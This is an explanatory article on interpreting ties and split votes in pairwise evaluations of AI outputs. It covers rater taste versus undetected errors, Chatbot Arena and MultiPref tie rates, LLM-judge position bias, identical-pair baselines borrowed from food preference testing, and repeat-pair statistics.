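# When raters call two AI outputs equal: telling real parity, differing taste and undetected differences apart

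## What a tie or a split vote can mean

Pairwise comparison is a way to evaluate AI systems in which a person, called a rater, reads a pair of responses to the same prompt and votes for the better one. Researchers use it mostly for open-ended work that has no answer key, such as explaining an idea or drafting a letter. Some studies let raters cast a tie vote if they think neither response is better, while others require them to pick a winner, a design known as forced choice. When both systems are strong, there is often no clear winner, either because many raters vote tie or because of a split vote, in which different raters pick opposite winners for the same pair.

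The best-known collection of such votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter their own prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) lists four labels in the site's older public data: a win for model A, a win for model B, "tie" and "tie (bothbad)".

### How votes become rankings and training data

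Leaderboards turn votes into ratings with formulas from competitive games. In the Elo system, used in chess, a model rated R_A has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)) against a model rated R_B. After each vote, A's rating changes by K × (result − expected score), where K sets the size of the change and the result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw. A model rated 1,200 has an expected score of 0.76 against one rated 1,000, so with K at 32 a draw lowers its rating by about 8 points and raises its rival's by the same amount. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption behind this update that a draw is evidence of equal skill.

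Developers also train models on votes. They fit a reward model, which gives each response a score r, and then train the language model to write responses with high scores. The usual formula sets the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B equal to the logistic function of r_A − r_B. It doesn't allow for ties, and many teams discard tied votes. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) does so both when training reward models and when testing them. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) instead adds a threshold φ, greater than 1. If the two responses have strengths λ_A and λ_B, A wins with probability λ_A / (λ_A + φλ_B), B wins with probability λ_B / (λ_B + φλ_A), and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Two responses of equal strength then tie with probability (φ − 1)/(φ + 1), which is one third when φ is 2.

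Researchers usually check how much raters agree before relying on their votes. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Two raters who agree on 70% of pairs, where chance alone would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.4. Low agreement shows that something is wrong with the idea of a single winner, but it doesn't show what the problem is.

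### Three readings of an undecided vote

An undecided vote may reflect real parity, meaning that neither response is better by the standard the evaluator wants to apply. Guo and colleagues print a nearly pure example from UltraFeedback, a dataset for training chat models. The prompt asks in what activity Ninette de Valois was professionally involved. Both responses name ballet and describe her as a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet in London. They differ in the order of the facts, and the first also puts its confidence at 95%. GPT-4, which scored this dataset in place of human raters, gave each response 8.5. Yet the dataset stores the first response as the preferred one, so a training method without ties learns a preference between two responses that are about equally good. Even here, parity depends on the standard, since an evaluator who rewards stated confidence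 has a reason to choose the first response.

The same result can come from taste, when raters see how the responses differ but have stable, conflicting preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response goes through a list of factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the recipient. Raters need no special knowledge to see the difference. Some want the list and others want the short answer, and a larger panel would not make them agree.

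The troubling case is an undetected difference, in which one response is better by the evaluator's standard but these raters, under these conditions, cannot tell. Zhang and colleagues also give a prompt that asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, meaning a number whose powers run through every member of the group. One response offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers and does not find generators. A rater without number theory sees a fluent description of a famous algorithm and has little reason to rate it below a correct answer. The raters disagreed on this pair, perhaps because a few knew the mathematics and rejected the response while the rest voted on something else. Zhang and colleagues classify the case under errors and note that raters may miss an error or may spot it and weigh it differently.

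If the two systems are equally good, the developer can choose between them by price or speed. If the raters' tastes differ, the developer has reason to offer a setting that users can change, and to avoid training on the majority's vote as if the minority had made a mistake. If the raters have missed a difference, the evaluation has failed, and the developer may release the worse system.

Ties and split votes can also come from raters who vote without reading the responses, rather than from parity, differing taste or undetected differences. If 20% of raters vote at random under forced choice and everyone else prefers response A, A receives only about 90% of the votes, and a pair with an obvious winner looks slightly contested. If the ballot has a tie button, a rater in a hurry can press it for every pair.

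Votes of "both are bad" can also contaminate a tie count. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) treats such a vote as a sign that neither answer, as the voter perceived it, reached the voter's threshold. A voter can find both answers useless and still think one is worse, but the ballot gives no way to record that. Researchers who count these votes as ties therefore mix pairs that raters found equal with pairs that raters did not rank. In that study, 17.0% of votes were "both are bad", nearly as many as the 18.7% that were ties.

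### Why vote totals are ambiguous

Suppose 250 raters judge one pair of outputs by forced choice and split 125 to 125. They may perceive no difference, so that each vote is a coin toss. Or half the population may firmly prefer A and the other half B, so that a randomly drawn rater votes for A with probability one half. In both cases, the expected result is 125 to 125 with a standard deviation of about 8. Each possible total is as likely in one case as in the other, so no test on the total can distinguish them, however many raters the evaluator adds.

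A count that leans one way is also ambiguous. Let g be the fraction of votes that are guesses, cast by raters who perceive no difference, and let t be the share of the remaining raters who prefer A. A's expected share is then g/2 + (1 − g)t, so different combinations of g and t can produce the same result. A result of 140 to 110 fits a panel with no guessers in which 56% like A better. A panel in which 220 people guess and the other 30 all see a serious flaw in B fits equally well, since half of 220 plus 30 makes 140. In the second case, an evaluator who reads the count as a mild majority taste would overlook a flaw noticed by every rater who saw a difference. The count also lies just inside the range that pure guessing produces 95% of the time, so many evaluators would report no difference.

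A tie button adds a third number, the share of ties, but the ambiguity remains because that share depends on the raters' threshold as well as on the responses. In the model of Guo and colleagues, raters with a threshold φ of 1.5 call two equal responses a tie 20% of the time. Raters with a φ of 4 call a tie 49% of the time even when one response has three times the strength of the other. Strength (λ) in such a model also reflects only what raters perceive, so an error that nobody notices does not lower it.

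Agreement statistics on a single pair also cannot distinguish guessing from an even split in taste. Two raters who guess agree half of the time, and so do two people drawn at random from a population whose tastes are evenly split, so kappa is zero in both cases.

Repeating the vote can show whether a split comes from firm but differing preferences or from guessing. If raters judge the same pair again without remembering their first vote, those with a firm preference choose the same response, while those who guessed switch half the time. Doubling the share of raters who switch therefore estimates the share who guessed, which can't be worked out from the vote total alone.

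However, repeating the comparison cannot separate real parity from an undetected difference. Suppose responses A and B are equally good except that B contains an error these raters cannot perceive. That pair has an undetected difference. Correcting the error produces real parity, but the new pair reads the same to the raters. Their votes follow the same distribution on both pairs, however often they see them, so no statistic computed from the votes can distinguish the pairs. Adding raters of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of that distribution. To tell the cases apart, the evaluator needs other evidence, from more skilled judges, better working conditions, errors whose location is already known, or tasks whose answers can be checked by machine or against a reference.

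A stable split also doesn't prove that raters differ only in taste. Raters who miss an error may still vote consistently on length, headings and tone. Suppose the 356-word answer about necklaces had contained a false claim about how silver reacts with skin, and no rater had noticed. Readers who like detail would have chosen it every time and those who like brevity would have rejected it, so the repeated votes would have looked exactly like a difference in taste. The same pair can involve both differing taste and an undetected difference, and repeating the vote shows only that raters respond to something.

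### What each reading predicts

Evaluators can gather the missing evidence with six kinds of test. In an identical pair, both responses are the same text, so the votes show how raters behave when there is no difference to find. In a repeat pair, the same rater judges the same pair again after an interval. To test for taste, evaluators look for a consistent pattern in each rater's preferences across many pairs. In expert re-annotation, people with proven skill in the subject judge the same pairs again. For a planted-error pair, the evaluator inserts an error of known kind and size into one response, then measures the detection rate (how often raters catch it) and the false-alarm rate (how often they report an error that is not there). A ground-truth task has a correct answer that anyone can check independently of the raters. The table lists the results to expect from each test when only one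 explanation applies. It also includes careless voting, which can produce results similar to the others.

| Test | Real parity | Taste | Undetected difference | Careless voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical pair, as a baseline | Votes on the real pair resemble votes on identical pairs | Fewer ties and more firm choices than on identical pairs | Votes on the real pair resemble votes on identical pairs | The same pattern everywhere, even on pairs with an obvious winner |
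| Repeat pair | Second vote matches the first at chance level | Rater names the same winner again | Second vote matches the first at chance level | Chance level, or the same side of the screen each time |
| Test for taste | No pattern across a rater's votes | A rater's choices follow a feature such as length or tone | No pattern, unless the rater votes on style | No pattern in content |
| Expert re-annotation | Experts also find no difference that matters | Experts see the difference and may divide as well | Experts converge on one response and can name the fault | Experts may find an easy winner |
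| Planted-error pair | Raters catch errors of the relevant kind and size | Raters catch them | Raters miss them, or report them as often where none exist | Raters miss even gross errors |
| Ground-truth task | Both responses are correct, or both fail alike | Both meet the checkable standard | One response is wrong and the votes do not show it | Votes ignore correctness even on easy items |

The columns for real parity and an undetected difference agree in the first three rows, apart from votes on style, and differ only in the last three. Planted errors test the raters, so they give only indirect evidence about the pair in question. If a panel catches nine out of ten planted arithmetic errors, there is good reason to believe that an undecided vote hides no arithmetic error, but little evidence about whether the panel would catch invented citations.

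### Parity of responses and parity of models

Leaderboards and purchasing decisions compare models, and a tie between models means something different from a tie between two responses. Suppose that models A and B answer 100 prompts, and that every rater prefers A on the 50 programming prompts and B on the 50 requests for letters. Each model wins half of the votes, so their ratings are equal, even though the raters agree on a winner for every prompt. A user who mostly writes code should find it easy to choose A. The totals would be the same if nobody could tell the responses apart on any of the 100 prompts.

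An evaluator needs several votes on each prompt to learn which composition produced a model-level tie, and Chatbot Arena rarely has them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that among model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes (votes that name a winner), over 99.9% of prompts appeared only once for a given pair. Lee also reports that the variance in win rate between prompts is about 1.5 times as large on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions with several human judgements each (the medians are 0.102 and 0.066). This comparison calls for caution because the win rate on a prompt with one vote can only be 0 or 1. A prompt on which raters would split evenly therefore looks the same as one on which they would all agree. Lee's estimate of within-prompt noise on Chatbot Arena is 0.000, as it must be with single votes, and some of the variation that the analysis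 attributes to differences between prompts may be within-prompt noise.

A model-level result without a clear winner may also mean only that the evaluator stopped too early. Lee estimates that detecting a win rate that differs from 50% by a margin δ, with 90% probability at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 2.63/δ² decisive votes. Detecting a true win rate of 60% therefore takes about 263 votes, and detecting one of 56% takes about 731. An evaluation that stops at 250 votes without finding a winner has ruled out large average differences but not modest ones. Unlike a difference that raters can't perceive, this problem can eventually be solved by collecting more votes from the same people.

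### How common ties are

Lee measured ties on Chatbot Arena among the well-sampled model pairs. The median tie rate across these pairs was 11.4%, and a tenth of them had rates above 22.9%. Where the margin between the two models was at most 0.10, so that neither won more than 60% of decisive votes, the median tie rate was 21.1%. Tie rate and margin had a correlation of −0.575 across all the pairs, so more lopsided pairs tended to have fewer ties. Lee's main analysis has only 34 well-sampled pairs, six of them with margins of 0.10 or less, so the 21.1% median comes from a handful of pairs. With 34 pairs, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.29 to −0.76. The tenth-percentile margin is 0.082 in the main text and 0.133 in the appendix on ties, which suggests that the two analyses used slightly different data.

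Tang and colleagues report a much higher frequency, with draws making up roughly 30–40% of votes in each of three datasets from the same platform. Much of the gap probably comes from whether "both are bad" votes are counted as ties. A Chatbot Arena sample of 7,738 votes in *DIAL* (2026) contains 814 ties and 1,494 votes for "both bad". Ties alone make up 10.5% of the sample, close to Lee's median, and adding the "both bad" votes raises the share to 29.8%, close to the lower end of Tang and colleagues' range. This explanation is an inference, because Lee does not state how the analysis of ties handled "both bad".

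The two studies' findings also differ on what produces ties. Tang and colleagues sorted 106,000 votes on text models by the gap between the models' ratings and found that the relative chance of a draw stayed close to 1 for nine tenths of the range and fell only to 0.89–0.96 for the widest gaps. The prompt mattered more. Among 3,000 votes whose prompts were graded by GPT-4.1, draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. When the researchers dropped draws from the rating updates, predictions of later votes improved by 0.5–3.0% in relative terms on average, depending on the rating system, while dropping the same number of votes at random gave no gain. The improvement is small, but if draws were good evidence of equal skill, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse.

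Lee analyzes pairs of models with many votes, whereas Tang and colleagues pool votes on 55 models and probably count "both bad" as a draw, so their findings may conflict less than they seem to. One would expect real parity on easy, objective prompts, because two competent models give the same correct answer. Neither study checked the responses for errors, so neither shows what share of the ties on harder prompts hid an error.

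The MultiPref dataset allows a closer look because it keeps every individual vote. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, it holds 10,461 pairs drawn from 5,323 distinct prompts. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts, defined as holders of a graduate degree in the relevant field, judged each pair. Each rater gave an overall preference, marked as clear or slight, and separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The dataset also records the time each rater spent. Kaufmann and colleagues removed pairs with very long texts, which left 9,846, and 26.32% of the annotations on those were ties. *ResponseRank* reports 227 raters, while *Diverging Preferences* reports 189.

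Outright disagreement is common in MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues counted 39% of its pairs as diverging, meaning that raters named opposite winners and at least one of them held more than a slight preference. In 11% of pairs, raters had significant preferences in opposite directions. Weighted kappa, an agreement measure that penalises a near miss less than a reversal, was 0.268. Zhang and colleagues attribute most such disagreement to taste and vague prompts, based on their own reading of a sample. Four different people judged each pair once, so the votes don't show which raters would have made the same choice again.

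MultiPref's 26% and Lee's 11.4% also come from different rating scales. A MultiPref rater who leaned faintly towards one response could mark a slight preference, while a Chatbot Arena visitor with the same leaning had to choose between a full win and a tie.

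## The ballot and the identical-pair baseline

Part of every tie rate comes from the ballot and voters' habits rather than from the responses. The Webis-ArgQuality-20 corpus holds 13,952 comparisons of written arguments. According to *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), human judges called between 14% and 18% of them tied, depending on the quality being judged. Mistral-7B, a small language model also used as a judge, declared a tie in up to 92% of cases. An evaluator who knows only that a panel tied on 30% of pairs can't say whether that is a lot. Interpreting the figure requires designing the ballot with undecided votes in mind and measuring how the same raters vote on pairs of identical responses.

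### Choices to make before the first vote

The most important choice is whether raters may decline to pick a winner. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2025), the current standard for comparing two consumer products, covers both forced choice and a "no preference" option. Forced choice is the wrong design for explaining undecided votes because its totals mix real preferences with guesses. Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove in *BayesJudge* (2026) that evaluators cannot infer from forced-choice votes how many raters would have called a tie.

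A single tie button is ambiguous. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) gives its LLM judge a "no preference" option because both answers may be correct or both incorrect. A human rater may also press the button because they don't know the subject well enough to judge. Separate buttons for "equally good", "both bad" and "cannot judge" distinguish these cases. "Cannot judge" is especially useful because it alerts the evaluator that the outputs may differ in ways the rater couldn't detect.

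The human votes that *DIAL* takes from MT-Bench include no "both bad" label, and 357 of the 1,199 votes (29.8%) are ties. That equals the combined share of ties and "both bad" votes on Chatbot Arena, which suggests that raters choose "tie" for pairs they would otherwise label "both bad". However, the prompts and raters differ, so the match may be a coincidence.

Offering more than one "no preference" option also raises the total share of people who choose one. In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2003), about 30% of people given two identical samples of potato chips chose "no preference" when the form had one such option, and as many as 60% did when it had two or three. An evaluator who splits the tie button therefore shouldn't compare the total share of undecided votes with that of a study that had one button.

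Asking raters how strong their preference is, as MultiPref does with "slight" and "clear", separates weak preferences from strong ones. The analyst can then count slight preferences as ties or as wins and see whether the conclusion changes. A ballot with only A, B and tie doesn't allow this.

Response order also affects votes, although less for people than for LLM judges. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where the order was random, humans chose the second response almost exactly half of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. Evaluators can measure this effect by counterbalancing, which means collecting half of the votes in each order. In the model of Zhang, Meng and colleagues, θ is the judge's preference for A and β is its bias toward the first response. The log-odds of A beating B are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and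 2θ − 2β when it comes second. Adding the two and dividing by 4 gives θ, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 4 gives β.

Suppose A wins 80% of the decisive votes when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0, so θ and β are both about 0.35. With no position effect, A would win 67% of the votes. An evaluator who always put A first would have reported 80%, and one who always put it second would have reported no difference.

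*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments* accepts a verdict only if the judge gives it in both presentation orders, and otherwise picks the winner at random. This makes sense in a tournament, where one output has to advance. An evaluator studying ties should instead record that the verdict changed with the order, because that is evidence that the judge saw little difference.

Each pair also needs several raters. If a population divides evenly between A and B, three raters will still be unanimous 25% of the time, and five raters about 6%. The evaluator should store every vote with the rater's identity and the order of the responses, not just the majority label. Later tests need to know who voted to check whether a rater repeats a choice or follows a consistent taste. Zhang, Meng and colleagues use per-rater votes to estimate how often each rater records a win, a loss or a tie when the underlying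 verdict is something else. On SummEval, a collection of scored summaries, their method found different voting patterns for experts and crowdworkers without being given any information about who was who.

After the vote, analysts must decide how to count the ties. Lee recomputed the Chatbot Arena margins by dropping ties, by giving each side half a vote, and by counting every tie against one of the two models. For closely matched models, the margins stayed small and the required number of votes stayed in the thousands under all three methods. Each method reduces three counts (each model's wins and the ties) to one margin, which discards the evidence about why the vote was undecided. An article in Quirk's, a market-research magazine, lists similar ways to redistribute "no preference" votes in product tests and recommends analyzing all three outcomes together.

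### Ties from coarse scales and winners without evidence

Researchers can easily measure the effect of the ballot with LLM judges by giving the same judge the same pair in several formats. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score responses to Chatbot Arena prompts one at a time, from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values, and the two scores were equal on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When GPT-5 compared the two responses side by side, it declared a tie on only 3.9% of the pairs, although the prompt allowed ties.

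Most of the tied scores hid a difference. In 3,662 of the pairs with equal scores, one response was better according to the dataset's reference labels. The direct comparison picked that response 78.5% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 66.3% where the reference gap was small to 94.1% where it was large. A vote count based on the scores would have shown a majority of ties, which an evaluator might have taken for parity. The reference labels are only a proxy for quality, and the result comes from one judge. Landesberg also found that comparison lost its advantage in a stricter test with four candidates per prompt and a fixed budget, so it isn't always the better format.

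Human raters have the same problem with scales. When Jeon and colleagues derived preferences from separate ratings of how much people liked each sample, the share with no preference rose. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) compared a nine-point liking scale with a six-point scale that mixed liking and intent to buy. The six-point scale produced the fewest stated preferences between identical samples, and they attribute this to its having fewer categories. A rater scoring out of five may give two strong AI responses a 4 each, even if they could say which is better.

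A judge can also overuse the tie option when it compares responses directly. *GenArena* (2026), a framework for evaluating image generation, tested a judge on pairs for which humans had named a winner. The judge agreed with the humans on 54.9% of the pairs when it could call a tie, and on 83.9% when it had to choose. Even if all of the remaining 45.1% had been ties, guessing at random on them would have raised agreement to only about 77%, so the judge had evidently detected some differences that it called ties. But these figures leave out pairs that humans had called ties, on which forced choice can only produce false winners.

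Instructions can change how often judges call a tie, just as the buttons on the ballot can. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, built pairs of answers with the same substance, one of which also displayed citations. On one such set, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time. Stricter instructions to ignore citations suppressed this preference, but some also made judges call a tie when one answer was moderately worse because it left out a necessary step of the reasoning. In the main test of this kind, two human annotators had both chosen the more complete answer in 91 of the 100 pairs. The judges' accuracy on pairs with a plainly wrong answer stayed at or above 93%, so a check on obvious errors would not have revealed the problem. Written guidelines that tell human raters to disregard style could have a similar effect, although Zhao and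 colleagues tested only LLM judges.

The opposite fault is to name a winner without evidence. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, took 29 questions, each with two strong responses, and had two OpenAI models compare each pair 50 times and score each response 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair, and for 28% of the questions, more than a fifth did. The average gap between the scores was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale, and neither judge's scores significantly favoured one set of responses.

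Yagubyan describes these as forced-choice verdicts, but both prompts in the paper's appendix allow "tie", and for one judge a tie was the most common verdict on three questions. The judges named winners on weak evidence even though they could have answered "tie".

Landesberg and Yagubyan both found close scores alongside decisive comparisons, but they drew different lessons from this pattern. Each lesson probably holds for part of the data. One of Yagubyan's judges returned the same verdict in all 50 trials on eight questions, and the other did so on ten. A small gap in scores on those questions more likely reflects a scale too coarse to show the difference, because a judge that couldn't detect one would not be so consistent. On the few questions where more than 40% of the verdicts differed from the most common one, a winner means little. A single round of votes can't distinguish these cases,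 so human evaluations need repeat pairs.

### How people vote when there is no difference

Sensory scientists, who study how people perceive food and other products, have long dealt with raters who pick winners without evidence. They give people a placebo pair, two samples of the same product, and count how many state a preference. In Kim and colleagues' tests with potato chips, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies, most people did. Kim and colleagues attribute these false preferences to hidden demands of the test. A person who has to say which juice is better has reason to assume that the juices differ.

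The share of people who state no preference between identical samples varies. Jeon and colleagues, who tested over 2,000 consumers in all, could not always confirm an earlier finding that 40% choose each sample and 20% choose neither. Moving the "no preference" option to another place on the form made no significant difference, but Korean consumers used the option less than Americans. In *Biases in paired preference tests* (2019), Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues gave pairs of grapefruit juice samples to 96 Americans and 192 Japanese people. When the samples were identical, 24% of the Americans and 9% of the Japanese stated no preference. If 12% of an American panel states no preference between two different juices, the panel has probably noticed a difference, because about twice as many would do so if the juices were identical. The same 12% from a Japanese panel would not suggest that anyone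 noticed a difference, because it is no lower than the 9% expected for identical juices.

Ennis and Ennis (2012) proposed that researchers measure, for each product category, the expected share of stated preferences on identical samples, which they called the identicality norm. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) explain in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that the norm can reveal groups with opposed tastes even if each person votes only once.

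Suppose raters vote on pairs of identical AI responses and choose A 35% of the time, B 35% of the time and a tie 30% of the time. If a target pair, meaning two different responses that the evaluator wants to compare, gets the same split, the raters probably perceived no difference. If another target pair gets 45% A, 10% tie and 45% B, the two responses are again level, but there are only a third as many ties as for identical pairs. Many raters must have perceived a difference and had opposing tastes.

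In a simple model of this comparison, a share p of raters perceives a difference and always names a winner, while the rest vote as they would on an identical pair. The share of ties is then 0.30 × (1 − p), so the observed share gives an estimate of p. Subtracting the expected votes of the raters who perceive no difference leaves an estimate of the votes of those who do.

| Pair | A | Tie | B | Estimated share who perceive a difference | Share of these who prefer A |
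|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical pair | 35% | 30% | 35% | 0% | n/a |
| Target with the same figures | 35% | 30% | 35% | 0% | n/a |
| Target with few ties | 45% | 10% | 45% | 67% | 50% |
| Target with a lean to A | 55% | 20% | 25% | 33% | 95% |

The last row shows why the norm is useful. An evaluator who dropped the ties would report that 69% of voters prefer A, which looks like a majority taste. According to the model, only a third of the raters perceived a difference, and nearly all of them chose A. We would expect this pattern if B had a flaw that most of the panel missed, so it would justify sending the pair to an expert.

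The model's main weakness is its assumption that every rater who perceives a difference names a winner. Some raters will see a difference and still find the two responses equally good, which makes the estimate of p too low. In the extreme case, a target could match the norm by accident because 30% of raters saw a difference but judged the responses equally good, while the rest split evenly between them. A tie rate well above the norm would mean either that raters are deliberately calling different responses equal or that the evaluator measured the norm on the wrong kind of material.

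### How many identical pairs

The norm is itself an estimate, so the statistical test that Ennis and Ennis had suggested produces too many false positives unless the norm rests on a very large sample, as Christensen and colleagues showed. Suppose that an evaluator treats the measured shares as exact and applies a chi-squared test, which sums the squared gaps between observed and expected counts after dividing each by the expected count. With n votes on the target and m votes on identical pairs, the true sampling variance is 1 + n/m times what the test assumes. For three outcomes, a nominal false-positive rate of 5% then becomes roughly 0.05 raised to the power 1/(1 + n/m), which is about 22% when m equals n, 9% when m is four times n, and 6.6% when m is ten times n.

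One way around this is to put both sets of counts into one table and test whether they could come from the same distribution, which accounts for sampling error in both. Take the norm of 35/30/35 and the target of 45/10/45. With 40 votes on each, the statistic is 5.0, short of the 5.99 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 60 votes on each, it is 7.5, which is significant. Even a fall in ties from 30% to 10% needs about 50 votes on each side to reach significance, and smaller shifts need many more. This calculation assumes that every vote comes from a different rater.

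Christensen and colleagues compared five chi-squared tests by simulation. Two of them had acceptable false-positive rates at the sample sizes common in recent research and high power to detect real differences. One of those two produces a statistic that can be split into parts. In the example, such a split would attribute the whole statistic to the number of ties and none of it to the balance between A and B, which fits the interpretation that raters have opposed tastes.

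To estimate the norm alone, an evaluator who expects about 30% ties and wants a margin of error of five percentage points needs roughly 320 votes on identical pairs. The raters should come from the same population as those in the real comparisons, use the same ballot and see similar prompts. Twenty identical pairs mixed in with a few hundred ordinary ones are enough if about 16 raters judge each identical pair, although repeated votes by one person give less information than votes by different people.

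Removing every rater who names a winner in an identical pair greatly reduces the sample, as Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) noted in *Paired Preference Tests*. If 30% of raters normally call identical pairs ties, this screening would remove 70% of the panel, including people who guess when there is no difference but would catch a real error.

Some designs build identical samples into the test. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues (2015) compared three such designs, using 100 consumers who tasted drinks with 7% or 8% sugar and chips with full or reduced salt. In the placebo test, each person judged one pair of different samples and one pair of identical ones. The triadic test used three samples, two of them identical, and the tetradic test used two pairs of identical samples. In the triadic and tetradic tests, people who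 stated no preference then had to try to tell the samples apart.

Fewer than 30% chose "no preference" in any of the tests. People chose it whether or not they could tell the samples apart, so the answer doesn't show that a person perceived no difference. Even people whose preferences were consistent within the triadic and tetradic tests contradicted themselves between tests. The results were preliminary, but they give a reason to add a question to the AI ballot asking raters who vote tie whether the responses differ in any way that matters.

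### Identical texts

Researchers have begun to include pairs of identical language-model responses in rating tasks, though as a check on attention. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) hid two such pairs among the 41 or 42 items that each of its eight annotators judged. The annotators rated overall similarity on a five-point scale in one round, and similarity of meaning and of form in another. Of the 48 ratings of identical pairs, 46 were the maximum of 5 and two were 4.

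This suggests the annotators were careful, but it isn't an identicality norm, because the instructions asked them to judge only how alike the responses were, not which was better. *Assessing the Bias of Preference, Detection, and Identification Measures of Discrimination Ability*, a study of taste tests, treats "which do you prefer?" and "are these the same or different?" as separate tasks, each with its own biases. People who recognise identical samples when asked about similarity might still name a winner when asked about quality.

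Text also differs from juice because readers can compare two passages word for word. If raters notice that the passages are identical and press tie every time, the baseline will be close to 100% ties, and raters will then seem to perceive a difference in almost any real pair. Identical pairs probably work best with long responses, which raters compare from memory. For short responses, paraphrased pairs may give a better baseline, but the evaluator should have someone check that they are equivalent. Zhao and colleagues had two annotators check 200 such pairs, and the annotators agreed that 183 were equivalent. Raters may still prefer one version's wording or layout, in which case the tie rate on these pairs will understate how often people choose tie when they perceive no difference.

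Identical texts are a good check for bias towards one side of the screen, even when raters recognise the duplication, because a lopsided vote between two copies can't come from the content. Zhao and colleagues ran 1,600 such comparisons on two LLM judges to separate general position bias from the effect of citations.

Even a well-measured norm covers only what raters perceive and how they vote on it. Qiu and colleagues reprint two answers from Infinity-Chat, a dataset of open-ended questions. Both respond to a request for an example of a linear graph, which is a set of points joined in a row. The longer answer correctly says that the two end points each have one connection. The shorter one says that every point has two, which describes a closed loop and contradicts the answer's own drawing. Twenty-five annotators gave the longer answer an average of 3.20 out of 5 and the shorter one 3.92.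 They may have missed the error, or seen it and cared more about brevity. No number of identical pairs could settle which, so an evaluator would have to use planted errors to measure separately whether such raters notice such mistakes.

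## Asking the same raters again

Identical pairs show how a panel votes when the two outputs are the same. Repeat pairs, which the same raters judge more than once, help to show whether votes on two different outputs reflect preference or chance. Market researchers have long used repeat pairs to test food and drink, and the same calculations work for AI outputs with a few corrections.

### Showing a pair twice

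The second vote is informative only if the rater makes it afresh. People who remember their first choice tend to repeat it, to save effort or to avoid looking inconsistent, which makes their preferences look more stable than they are. If 64% of a panel perceives no difference between two responses and votes at random both times, half of these raters switch, which is 32% of the panel. If four in ten of them instead remember their first vote and repeat it, only 19% of the panel switches. An analyst who expects half of all guessers to switch will then conclude that 38% of the panel guessed, rather than 64%.

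A delay before the repeat comparison makes raters less likely to remember their first choice. Moody, a market researcher at Burke Marketing Research, described tests in which tasters repeated the comparison later in the same interview. Raters probably remember a chatbot's paragraph better than tasters remember a food, so AI evaluators need a longer gap, with other pairs in between. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that draw on stored facts about the user, raters repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices.

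Waiting days before asking again creates its own problems. Some raters don't come back, and those who do may be more careful than the rest. Others learn something in the meantime, or change their idea of what a good answer is, and so have a reason to switch. The direction of the switches is a partial check on this, because guessers switch from A to B as often as from B to A, while raters who have all learned the same thing switch mostly one way.

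The order of the responses matters too. Qiu and colleagues reversed it when they repeated pairs in their study of how similar responses are. A rater who always votes for the response on the left looks perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, but switches every time if it is reversed. In the reversed case, an analyst who doubles the switching rate counts that rater twice. Reversing the order for a random half of the repeats is safer. Raters who vote by position then switch half of the time overall, as guessers do, and the difference in switching rates between the two halves shows what share of raters vote by position. If 20% of raters switch when the order stays the same and 30% switch when it changes, about 10% are voting by position.

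Guessers may also switch more than half of the time. Moody describes a taster who picks A with little conviction, can see that the two products look different, and picks B the second time to balance the votes. Someone rating AI outputs could do the same if they think the evaluator wants balanced votes.

### The doubling rule

In Moody's worked example, 250 people compare two oatmeal recipes. In the first test, 55% prefer recipe A (137 people to 113). When they taste the pair again, 80 people switch, 40 in each direction. Since about half of all guessers switch, these 80 imply another 80 who also guessed but repeated their first choice by chance. So 160 people (64%) could not tell the recipes apart, and 90 could.

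Of the 170 people who chose the same recipe twice, 97 chose A and 73 chose B. Removing the 40 guessers on each side who repeated their choice by chance leaves 57 people who really prefer A and 33 who really prefer B, or 63% against 37%. The overall vote was nearly even, but the minority of tasters with a real preference clearly favor A. In general, if a share s of the raters switches, the estimated guessing share is 2s. Doubling the rate also doubles its margin of error. With 250 tasters, a switching rate of 32% is accurate to plus or minus about 6 percentage points, so the guessing share could be anything from 52% to 76%.

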